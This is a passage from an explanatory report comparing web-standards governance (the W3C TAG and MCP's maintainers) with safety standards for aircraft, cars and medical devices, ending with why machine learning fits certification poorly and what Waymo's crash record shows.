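Mike West, a Google engineer, asked the TAG to review First-Party Sets in February 2019. In its 2021 response, the TAG called the proposal "harmful to the web in its current form", AdExchanger reported. One of its main objections was architectural. Browsers use a site's "origin", roughly its address, to decide which pages may share data, and many other web standards rely on this boundary. Slashdot's *W3C Slaps Down Google's Proposal To Treat Multiple Domains as Same Origin* quotes the TAG's worry that the proposal "weakens the concept of origin" without a full study of the consequences. Among other browser makers, Mozilla and Brave called the feature harmful, while Apple's feedback was positive, according to gHacks' *Brave joins Mozilla in declaring Google's First-Party Sets feature harmful to privacy*.

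Google kept working on the proposal, moving it from one W3C community group to another, and says that the design "evolved significantly" along the way. But when TAG members closed their review in June 2022, Guy (2022) wrote on their behalf that they did "not feel that our suggestions are resulting in evolution of the feature". Both accounts could be true, since a design can change a lot but not in the way a reviewer wanted. Google's *Related Website Sets* announced a new name for the feature with Chrome 117 in 2023, as the company rolled it out.

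Then, in July 2024, Google dropped its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome by default. The TAG responded within days with a formal finding, *Third Party Cookies Must Be Removed* (Guy, Appelquist and Beeman, 2024), but it had no more effect than the review, and Chrome kept the cookies. In October 2025, Google announced in its *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that it was retiring Related Website Sets and many related features, citing low adoption. Its notice to developers, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, also explained that Related Website Sets was meant for a browser without third-party cookies, which Chrome no longer planned to remove.

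The TAG identified a serious conflict and explained it in public, but Google released the feature anyway and withdrew it after its own plans changed. The criticism may have discouraged some websites from using the feature. It's hard to tell, because few sites would have wanted it once the cookies it was meant to replace were staying.

### Who controls the Model Context Protocol?

MCP, which links AI models to tools and data, began at Anthropic. In December 2025 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2025) announced the same day. The new foundation has a governing board and a technical committee, but neither controls the protocol.

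The governing board manages the budget, recruits members and approves new projects. When the Model Context Protocol moved, its team said that projects would keep "full autonomy over their technical direction". The technical committee has one representative from each of the eight Platinum members. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) describes the committee's job as setting requirements for new projects and reviewing applications, so its role is closer to admissions than to architectural review.

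Other parts of the Agentic AI Foundation could eventually do something closer to architectural review. Nalley lists seven working groups, including ones on security and identity, which send proposals to the board and the technical committee. The foundation also has a chief technology officer who is responsible for, among other things, a "reference architecture". MCP's maintainers could still decline to follow it, because the foundation's projects are autonomous.

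Six Core Maintainers and two Lead Maintainers control the Model Context Protocol specification. They meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. The Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. Under the project's governance rules, Lead Maintainers should explain their reasoning publicly, but there is no limit on their terms. Only a Lead Maintainer can propose a change to those rules, and the change needs approval from two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and from the Linux Foundation's legal entity for its projects.

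Maintainers of the Model Context Protocol serve as individuals, and companies have no seats. Soria Parra's *Model Context Protocol Governance* (2025) gives one reason as to "prevent capture by any single organization". But both Lead Maintainers, Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work at Anthropic, according to Builder Daily's *MCP expands maintainer team* (2026). The Core Maintainers include people from OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, but they cannot overrule a Lead Maintainer's veto. Individual membership alone therefore doesn't prevent capture, although this isn't evidence that Anthropic has captured the protocol. The IETF's limit on nominating-committee members from the same employer is a stronger safeguard.

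### A security gap between two proposals

MCP has no separate architecture committee, so its own maintainers have to notice when one decision undermines another, as happened with logging in.

Many apps that connect through MCP use OAuth, a system from the IETF that lets software act for a user without knowing the user's password. The user logs in at an authorisation server, which sends the app a temporary code. The app then returns the code to the server and gets access to the user's account.

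An app that uses several authorisation servers can be vulnerable to a mix-up attack if an attacker runs one of them. The attacker steers the user to an honest server while the app still has the attacker's server recorded as the one in use. The user logs in, the honest server sends the app a code, and the app passes the code to the attacker. In a hospital, this might give whoever runs a malicious scheduling tool access to the pharmacy system.

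There are two usual defences. An app can give each server a different return address, which identifies the server a code came from. Or the server can put its name in the reply, and the app can check it against the expected name. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification* standardises the second method.

*Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, July 2025) proposed an easier way for apps to identify themselves to unfamiliar servers, in which each app would publish a file containing its name and return addresses. The proposal met a real need, because users often want to connect an app to a server that its developer has never heard of. Carleton and Parecki discussed six risks, ranging from denial-of-service attacks to extra work for developers, but did not mention mix-up attacks. Apps that used the new method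 could no longer use the first defence, because a fixed file cannot list a separate return address for every server an app might connect to.

*Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, March 2026) described the conflict and proposed relying on the second defence. Carleton, a Core Maintainer, sponsored the proposal, and Parecki was among the reviewers. The maintainers accepted it in May and included it in the version of the protocol released on 28 July. If a reply contains the server's name, apps must now check it and reject the reply if the name is wrong. Servers "should" send their names but don't have to, because not every server does so yet. Lauber left open making this compulsory later.

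The Model Context Protocol (2026) team wrote in its release announcement that the change "closes an authorization-server mix-up hole", but it does so only when the server supports it. The Model Context Protocol guidelines require a conformance test before such a proposal becomes final, but the tests that the Model Context Protocol (2026) team added in May covered only the apps. The test suite could not yet perform the kind of login needed to check the servers.

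The maintainers published the new registration method in November 2025. By late December an engineer had pointed out on the project's issue tracker that the method made the first defence hard to use. Lauber's proposal came at least three months after that, and the release took another four. The original proposal conflicted with a defence in a different document. Lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the oversight, since Parecki is an editor of the next version of OAuth, but a reviewer whose job was to compare the two documents might have found the conflict before the maintainers adopted the method.

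### Compared with a design authority

Aerospace and rail projects often have a design authority, a named person or body that is accountable for a system's design and must approve every change to it. For a civil aircraft in Europe, the nearest equivalent is the company that holds the type certificate, which is the regulator's approval of the design. Some changes also need the regulator's approval.

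| | IAB | TAG | MCP's Lead Maintainers | Aircraft design authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | None over a standard's design | None, though members help decide formal objections | Over any change to the specification | Over any change to the design |
| Accountability | To the nominating committee, at reappointment | To W3C's members, at elections | Must explain decisions publicly; no term limit | To the regulator, customers and courts |
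| Access to implementations | No right to inspect them | No right to inspect them | Run official software kits and tests, but cannot inspect companies' products | Holds the design data and can get more from suppliers |
| Changes after release | No control over products | No control over products | Control new versions, but cannot make anyone upgrade | Approves changes to the design and issues repair instructions |
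| Duty to investigate failures | None | None | None in the governance rules | Yes, by law |

The Lead Maintainers' veto applies only to the specification. They can keep a bad idea out of it, but they cannot stop a pump manufacturer from implementing it badly or from selling pumps that use an old version.

Access to implementations would matter in the double-dose case. The accident depends on a server that waits 30 seconds and a pump that takes 40, and a standard might specify neither number. Someone who read only the standards could see that repeated orders might be dangerous. To find out whether this hospital's pump would give two doses, they would need to examine the installed system or get its settings from the suppliers. A design authority can require suppliers by contract to provide this information, whereas the IAB can only ask for it.

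EU aviation rules require the holder of a type certificate to collect and investigate reports of failures, and to tell the regulator about a possible unsafe condition within 72 hours. If a patient died after a pump gave a double dose, the hospital would probably tell the pump's manufacturer and the medical regulator. The people who wrote the network protocol might never hear about it, and their rules wouldn't require them to find out.

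A design authority can still make serious mistakes. Boeing had the powers in the last column when two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. But investigators knew whose design it was, and regulators could ground the aircraft until Boeing had changed it. When a hospital assembles a system from an AI model, a protocol and a pump, no one is answerable for the whole design in this way unless the hospital or a supplier agrees to be.

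### Why coherence is not safety

A good architectural reviewer would probably catch the double dose. They would ask what happens when a connection closes before the pump replies, notice that the agent's and the pump's specifications are based on different assumptions, and suggest giving every order a unique number so the pump could ignore a repeat.

Suppose instead that the agent orders ten times the correct dose and sends the order only once. The agent has proved its identity, the order has a unique number and the pump can process it. The specifications now fit together, so the reviewer has nothing to object to. Park and Siddique's requirements would not help either, because they leave out model behaviour and model evaluation.

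A safety assessor would start with the patient. The assessor would list the ways the patient could get too much of the drug, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, and ask for evidence that the safeguards work. Conflicting specifications would be one item on the list, along with a wrong weight in the patient's record, an AI model that misreads a doctor's note, and a nurse who has learned to approve every request without reading it.

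The two kinds of review can also disagree about the same design. MCP's maintainers reasonably let authorisation servers omit their names, since a strict rule would have cut apps off from servers that had not yet been updated. A hospital's assessor could check the few servers the hospital uses and refuse to connect the pharmacy system to any that omitted its name. The assessor can be stricter because the decision affects only one hospital. An assessor might also accept a design that an architect would reject as ugly, such as two incompatible alarm systems, if tests showed that staff responded reliably to both.

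Architectural reviewers consider some kinds of harm. For example, the TAG's concerns about First-Party Sets included privacy. But they review a proposal before most of the products that will use it exist, so they cannot know how often those products will fail or who will use them. A safety case is an argument about a stated use, so it is hard to make one for a general-purpose protocol, which has no single use.

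### The case for weak powers

Many engineers would regard the weakness of these committees as deliberate and healthy, partly because a bad decision about an interface can usually be reversed. MCP came out in November 2024, and in July 2026 its maintainers removed the opening handshake and the sessions that earlier versions had used. They also marked three original features for removal. If a powerful committee had spent two years perfecting the first version, developers would have had to wait, and the committee might still have chosen sessions.

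Reversing a decision takes longer when the protocol is inside medical equipment, and it cannot undo injuries that happen in the meantime. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that MCP previously had no formal policy on removing features. The new policy guarantees at least twelve months' notice. That is reasonable for a web company, but a hospital may keep an infusion pump for ten years, and its manufacturer may have to repeat safety tests before changing the software.

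Weak committees also leave room for experiments. Google was able to build First-Party Sets despite the TAG's objections, and the web kept working. A committee with a veto would have stopped that feature, but it might also have stopped good ones. The TAG also took about two years to give its first answer. An architectural committee may not be the right body to weigh every issue. The UK's competition regulator worried that removing third-party cookies would help Google's advertising business at the expense of its rivals, which is not a question of web architecture.

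This argument depends on who bears the consequences of a failed experiment. Website owners who adopted First-Party Sets had to do some extra work when it ended. Patients connected to an experimental dosing system could die, which is why medical experiments normally need participants' consent and a review by someone other than the inventor.

The third argument is that companies have reason to capture a committee that can block products, as the steel companies did when they packed the vote on plastic conduit. Having four candidates for four seats is not much of a problem while the TAG only gives advice. If the TAG could keep a feature out of every browser, a large company would have good reason to put up its own candidates, who could easily win an otherwise uncontested election.

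MCP's maintainers already have a veto, so the same worry applies to them. The main protection is the specification's open licence. If the Lead Maintainers favoured one company too obviously, others could copy the specification and develop it separately. That threat probably restrains them, but if it were carried out, tools and apps that now work together would gradually become incompatible. A hospital might then have to connect its pumps to both versions.

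## How did consensus standards come to govern aircraft, cars and medical devices?

Standards committees have written many of the rules for machines that can kill people when they fail. The committees had no power to stop a product themselves, but their rules had force because others enforced them.

In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Thousands of boilers had exploded in the previous century, but ASME recounts in a history of its boiler code that hardly any of those accidents got national attention. After Brockton, Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its boiler laws in 1908, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. ASME formed a committee in 1911 and published its first code in 1915, so Massachusetts was regulating boilers before ASME had a code.

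ASME's first boiler code was 114 small pages. By 2001 the code had passed 16,000 pages, more than 800 volunteers were maintaining it, and 49 of the 50 states had adopted parts of it by law. No state legislature could have written a code that long. Inspectors, not ASME's volunteers, check the boilers. Many of them work for insurance companies, and the power to shut down a dangerous boiler belongs to the state.

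The US federal government later made this kind of borrowing its default. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be unlawful or impractical, though agencies still decide how much risk is acceptable. An agency that writes its own standard instead must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. Under OMB's Circular A-119, a standards body qualifies if it is open, balances the interests involved, offers due process and appeals, and decides by consensus.

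Regulators borrow consensus standards partly for speed. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop where speakers said that a new rule from the US workplace-safety regulator can take 10 to 12 years. They added that the regulator's standards aren't meant to be novel, so it relies on consensus bodies to do much of the technical work first.

### From a hazard to a number

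IEC 61508, the general standard for safety in electronic control systems, gives engineers a method for turning a risk into requirements. They identify a hazard, decide how often it may tolerably cause harm, and work out how reliable the protection against it has to be. The answer falls into one of four safety integrity levels. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists approximate hourly failure rates for them, which correspond to these upper limits:

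| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 11 years |
| 2 | Fewer than 1 in 1 million | 114 years |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 in 10 million | 1,140 years |
| 4 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million | 11,400 years |

The hourly rates apply to protection that works continuously or very often. For a device that seldom has to act, such as a boiler cutoff, engineers use the chance that it fails when needed.

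Suppose a factory robot works next to one worker, and a speed limiter keeps its arm slow enough to be harmless. The hazard is that the limiter fails and the arm hits the worker's head at full speed.

1. The company decides that the yearly chance of this hazard killing the worker must be no more than 1 in 100,000.
2. The worker is within reach of the arm a tenth of the time, and engineers estimate that one blow in ten would be fatal. So one dangerous failure in a hundred causes a death.
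3. The limiter may therefore fail dangerously once in 1,000 years.
4. The robot runs for 2,000 hours a year, so that is one failure in 2 million hours.
5. This is between one in a million and one in 10 million, so the limiter needs level 2.

If the worker were always within reach, the limit would be one failure in 20 million hours, and the limiter would need level 3.

The arithmetic is simple, but the company must first choose how many deaths are tolerable, usually with a regulator's guidance. This isn't an engineering decision, and IEC 61508 doesn't specify a figure. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as roughly the most a worker should face from a job as a whole.

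The level then determines how the company must build the limiter. For electronic parts, engineers can often estimate a failure rate from how long similar parts have lasted. Software fails when it meets a situation its developers got wrong, rather than by wearing out, and nobody can look up how often that will happen. IEC 61508 therefore calls for stricter design and testing methods at higher levels, on the assumption that these will make software reliable enough.

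### Aircraft: one in a billion

Aviation's best-known safety figure, a limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours for each type of catastrophic failure, came from a regulator. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces it to the British authorities who certified Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they set a limit of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. Because analysing every hazard jointly was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them.

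The FAA still uses this figure, but meeting it isn't enough. A single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is, and a manufacturer can't use a low calculated probability to dismiss a failure that experience indicates can happen.

Software gets a level that depends on the worst thing its failure could do. The levels come from DO-178C, which RTCA, an American non-profit, wrote with its European counterpart EUROCAE. The first version dates from 1982. According to Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, the joint committee for the current one met from March 2005 to November 2011. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the number of objectives a developer has to meet at each level:

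| Worst effect of a failure | Highest rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: a few people seriously injured or killed | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: possible injuries, much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
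| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it also requires more independent verification and stricter testing. Someone other than the author must verify 30 of the objectives at level A, compared with 18 at level B. Level C tests must run every statement in the program. Level B tests must also make every decision in the code produce each possible outcome, and level A tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result on its own.

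The rates in the table apply to failures of aircraft systems, and DO-178C doesn't assign them to software. Testing could not confirm such a rate. To be 95% confident that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, equivalent to a thousand aircraft flying non-stop for more than 300 years. Because regulators cannot measure the rate, they accept compliance with DO-178C's objectives as evidence of careful work.

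The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting the agency's rules for software. A company that chooses DO-178C must follow it in full and show the FAA any of the evidence on request. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a matching policy, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), under which an alternative must be equally safe and needs the agency's approval. A company could therefore use another method, but it would have to convince the regulator that the method is acceptable, whereas DO-178C is already accepted.

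DO-178C's objectives are meant to show that software meets its requirements. Holloway and Graydon found that the standard relies on a separate safety process to make sure those requirements are safe. When they tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind the objectives, they found several points where neither DO-178C nor its supporting documents explained why meeting a set of objectives should be enough.

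### Cars: approval before sale or recall afterwards

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Engineers score each hazard for severity (1 to 3), for how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (1 to 4) and for how hard it would be for the driver to avoid that harm (1 to 3). A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. Power steering that suddenly turns the wheel at motorway speed scores 3, 4 and 3 and gets level D. If nobody is driving, engineers would normally have to give the worst score, 3, for avoiding harm.

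The ISO committee comes closer to deciding what is acceptable. A company using IEC 61508 has to pick a tolerable rate of harm, but the ISO committee has already assigned a level to each combination of scores.

No US federal safety standard requires ISO 26262. *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how the agency writes its own standards and manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply, "by whatever reasonable means they choose". NHTSA then tests some vehicles itself. By law its standards must be objective, so that repeating a test under identical conditions gives identical results. That is easier to achieve for braking distance than for a judgement about how well a company analysed its hazards, which is probably one reason ISO 26262 has stayed outside the federal rules. Carmakers impose it on suppliers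 by contract instead.

European countries approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, using regulations agreed at the United Nations. Some of these regulations give ISO 26262 a more formal role. The regulation on automated lane keeping, for example, requires the people who assess a manufacturer's safety work to be competent in ISO 26262.

The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers, calls the European approach "verify-but-trust" and the American one "trust-but-verify". It argues that many companies find the American system stricter, because NHTSA can take any new car from a dealer and test it, and companies whose cars fail face large fines. The council has an interest in defending self-certification, but it's right that regulators can enforce standards without approving cars before sale. NHTSA can order a recall for a safety defect even if the car meets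 every federal standard. It has also issued guidance on using its enforcement powers against faults in automated systems, including fully self-driving cars.

Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the US government was developing requirements for how autonomous cars behave on the road. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA proposal to identify the driving skills a vehicle must demonstrate, in tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The proposal would begin by asking the public how to assess safety, so binding tests are probably some way off.

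### Medical devices: recognised standards

IEC 62304 covers how companies develop and maintain medical software. IEC and ISO committees wrote it together and published it in 2006. It puts software in class C if it could contribute to death or serious injury, class B if it could contribute only to lesser injuries, and class A if it could contribute to none. Classes B and C need a documented architecture, and class C also needs a detailed design for each unit of code.

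Manufacturers must assume that the software will fail, rather than estimate how often, and then consider what protection exists outside it. The software that sets an infusion pump's rate would normally be class C. A separate mechanical limit on the rate might justify a lower class for some drugs, if it made a serious overdose impossible. It wouldn't for a drug that raises blood pressure, because too low a dose can also kill.

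Since 1997 US law has let the FDA formally recognise standards, in whole or in part. A company applying to sell a pump, for example, can declare that it followed a recognised standard instead of submitting some of the documents the FDA would otherwise want. A declaration for IEC 62304 can replace a description of how the company develops its software. FDA reviewers can still ask for the evidence behind the declaration, and they still review the pump, usually by comparing it with one already on the market. In the EU, notified bodies check the riskier devices.

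Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. Most recalls are voluntary, but the FDA can order one if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death.

### Who does what

| | Airborne software | Cars | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | RTCA and EUROCAE | ISO | IEC and ISO |
| Gives it official weight | FAA and EASA | Some UN regulations; no US federal standard | FDA, by recognition |
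| Checks before sale | Regulators and people they authorise | Approval authorities in Europe; the maker in the US | FDA; notified bodies in the EU |
| Can ground or recall | FAA and EASA | NHTSA; European authorities | FDA; European authorities |
| Investigates harm | Independent accident investigators, regulators and makers | Mainly NHTSA and makers | Makers and regulators |

In all three industries, the standards body collects what engineers know, gives them a shared vocabulary and calls for more work where the possible harm is greater. It doesn't inspect products or take them out of service.

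Different groups decided how much risk was acceptable in each industry. Regulators made that decision for aircraft, and a committee made much of it for car electronics. Medical device makers set their own criteria, which the FDA can challenge.

Lawsuits can give an outside expert access to a company's code and make the company answer for it in public, which regulators may not do. In 2011 NASA engineers working for NHTSA found no electronic cause for reports that Toyota cars had accelerated by themselves. Two years later an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash, after an expert who had spent months studying the company's code testified that it was defective and broke many rules of an industry coding standard. The verdict doesn't prove that NASA was wrong.

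### Can standards take the credit?

The US road death rate has fallen by 80% over six decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* credits a combination of vehicle design, automation and federal standards for features such as seat belts and airbags. Those are government standards, and most of the period predates ISO 26262. ASME calls the record of boilers built to its code "outstanding", but ASME publishes the code. Welding and materials also improved over the same century, and factories replaced steam engines with electric motors.

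Aviation software looks like the best case for consensus standards, but according to Daniels (2014), no public data showed that the standard then in use, DO-178B, was the reason for its safety record. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* observed that the world had more than 22,000 certified jets and that nobody had blamed software for the loss of one in passenger service. Daniels, who worked in the industry, found this "comforting and surprising" given the lack of evidence for DO-178B, which DO-178C has since replaced. One analysis of aircraft software had found no significant difference in anomaly rates between levels A and B. When software contributed to incidents, it had mostly done what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe. Daniels wrote before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor.

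Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, make the objection more generally. Companies that follow standards may also be more careful, and that care, rather than the standards, may prevent accidents. The worst accidents are too rare for easy comparison, and manufacturers are reluctant to release data on defects. A standard may also miss the decision that matters most. ISO 26262 applies to an electronic stability control system if the manufacturer fits one, but whether to fit one may matter more for safety. In the US, NHTSA made the systems compulsory.

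The objection is right that accident rates alone can't show how much a standard contributes, but standards may still improve safety. Graydon and Holloway suggest several ways they might do so, including by giving certifiers leverage. Even a vague requirement could improve safety if it lets an experienced inspector refuse to certify a system until the company changes the design. The benefit would then depend on the inspector, so a country that copied the standard without having such inspectors wouldn't get it.

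Daniels proposed an experiment in which engineers would take existing open-source software, verify it to level D, then C, B and A, and count the defects they found at each stage. Daniels warned that without this evidence, a company cutting costs could drop the part that was keeping people safe. Anyone adapting these standards to AI must likewise decide which objectives to keep without knowing which ones prevent accidents.

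## Why does machine learning not fit existing safety standards?

DO-178C and the equivalent standards for cars and medical devices assume that people write software to meet requirements that others can read and check. In machine learning, engineers collect examples of the right answer, and a training program adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the examples. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished software follows.

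A pedestrian detector is a typical case. It is a perception network, a neural network that interprets sensor data, in this case images from a car's camera. Its developers might collect a million street scenes, pay people to draw a box around every pedestrian, and train the network to draw the same boxes. The result may be far better than anything engineers could program by hand, but much of the evidence that certifiers normally ask for doesn't exist for it or gives them very little information.

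### What a pedestrian detector lacks

Certifiers expect a complete specification. An engineer can write that the brakes shall respond within a tenth of a second, and a tester can check it. "Detect pedestrians" is harder to specify, because nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. The labelled training images have to serve as the definition, and they leave gaps. If none of them shows a person carrying a mattress, nobody has decided what the network should do about one. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes the same problem in aircraft, where the intended behaviour comes from training instead of written "shall" statements.

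Developers can reduce the problem by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which the network may operate, such as city streets in daylight. EASA's approach to machine learning depends on these domains, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, reports that developers get no further guidance on how to define them.

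Under DO-178C, developers must also trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement, so that reviewers can find code that no requirement calls for. In the pedestrian detector, no particular weight is responsible for detecting people at night. If tests show that the network misses people in dark coats, engineers can't fix the problem by correcting a line of code. They add more pictures of people in dark coats and retrain the network, which changes weights throughout it and might make it worse at detecting children.

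Test coverage also loses its meaning for neural networks. In ordinary software, a statement that no test has run shows where more testing is needed. A neural network does much the same multiplications and additions for every image, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage. Testing every combination of active units instead would be impossible, because a network with only 300 units that are either on or off has about 2 × 10^90 combinations, and a pedestrian detector has many more units.

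Safety engineers usually list the ways each part can fail, such as a valve sticking or a wire breaking, and design protection against each one. A machine-learning detector can fail even when no part is broken. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each change wiped the record of her earlier movement. Uber's designers had also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

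Finally, a certificate applies to a fixed design. Engineers can freeze a network's weights after training, and the FAA plans to start with networks of this kind. But a frozen network can become outdated as conditions on the road change. A detector trained before electric scooters became common may do badly at detecting people riding them. Companies also want to retrain their networks as they collect more data, and each new version may behave differently in situations where the developers didn't intend any change. Moving a finished network from the computers that trained it to a smaller computer in the vehicle can also alter its outputs slightly.

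People in the field disagree about how deep the mismatch goes. *WG-114*, EUROCAE's page on its working group for AI in aviation, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", while Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs as "neither random nor unpredictable". They are right about a frozen network, which normally gives the same answer for the same image. The difficulty is that a slightly different image might get a very different answer.

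Ordinary software can also have bad specifications, as Daniels found in aircraft incidents, but a reviewer can read a written requirement and object to it before anyone builds anything. With a training set of a million street scenes, the reviewer has to think of what might be missing before they can check for it.

### How much can testing prove?

If engineers cannot learn enough by inspecting a network, they can test it and count the failures. If each trial independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

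For example, if the detector spots the pedestrian in all 3,000 test encounters, its miss rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, because a detector that missed 1 in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of spotting the pedestrian every time. By the same formula, aircraft software would have to run for 3 billion hours without failure to show a rate of no more than one failure per billion hours.

The formula is easy to misuse. Thirty images of the same pedestrian, recorded in one second, count as only one encounter. The encounters also have to resemble those the car will meet in use, so a perfect record in Phoenix is little evidence that the car can drive safely in snow. When engineers retrain the network, n goes back to zero unless they can show that the earlier results still apply.

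Engineers sometimes reach very low failure rates by combining parts. If a camera system and a radar system each miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same person only once in 100 million encounters. Testers could show each system's rate with 30,000 encounters without a miss, instead of the 300 million they would need for the pair. But this argument is only as strong as the evidence that the misses are unrelated. If the radar also misses 1% of the people the camera misses, the combined rate is 1 in a million, which is a hundred times worse.

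In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the formula to road deaths. The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before putting them on sale.

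### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now driven almost exactly the first of those distances. Waymo compared its record over 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, with the crash rates of human drivers in the same areas. Its published percentages imply roughly these numbers of crashes:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
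|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 440 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on those streets. Luck probably doesn't explain this. Three serious crashes happened, but even if a fleet like this would normally have had nine over the same distance, that would still be about 85% fewer than expected. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, published the data, and applied methods from peer-reviewed papers. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

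The comparison has limits. The average driver includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so the result doesn't show that Waymo is better than a sober and attentive driver. Waymo adjusted for where its cars drive but not for the time of day. It also pooled many versions of its software, which makes the average more precise but gives less information about the latest version. Rear-end crashes with injuries fell by only 48%, compared with 96% for crashes at intersections.

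Waymo hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant finding about deaths, so it doesn't claim one. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would average about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. The test requires 275 million miles with no deaths, slightly more than Waymo has driven, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died. The 95% figure isn't a finding about deaths either, because it combines them with serious injuries, which are more common.

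Simulations by Waymo give some indirect evidence that its cars would prevent many deaths of familiar kinds. They recreated fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because the simulations begin with mistakes that people made, they cannot show whether the cars would cause new kinds of deaths.

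### Closed freeways

Some of Waymo's new kinds of failure have happened on freeways, which the analysis leaves out. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026 after several cars drove into closed construction zones, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. SFist (2026) quotes a rider who said that his car sped up to highway speed among construction trucks and that police chased it. TechCrunch, cited in Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, found that in some cases the software had failed to recognise the construction zone and in others it had prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo issued a recall and later resumed the rides, starting in Phoenix.

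On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country and said there had been no collisions or injuries. *Fortune* reported this in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

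If nobody crashed, these events would not add to Waymo's crash figures even if the figures included freeways. But a safety engineer would take them seriously, because a car driving fast among road workers may avoid killing someone only by luck. They also show why averages can mislead when every car runs the same software. If the software misreads a barrier, any car in the fleet that reaches the same closure may make the same mistake, whereas a human driver's error is limited to that driver. A low average crash rate over millions of ordinary miles cannot show that the engineers have fixed an unusual failure.

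Waymo itself makes a similar distinction, using the crash figures to check its cars after release and a safety case to decide whether they are safe enough to release.

### Standards for failures without faults

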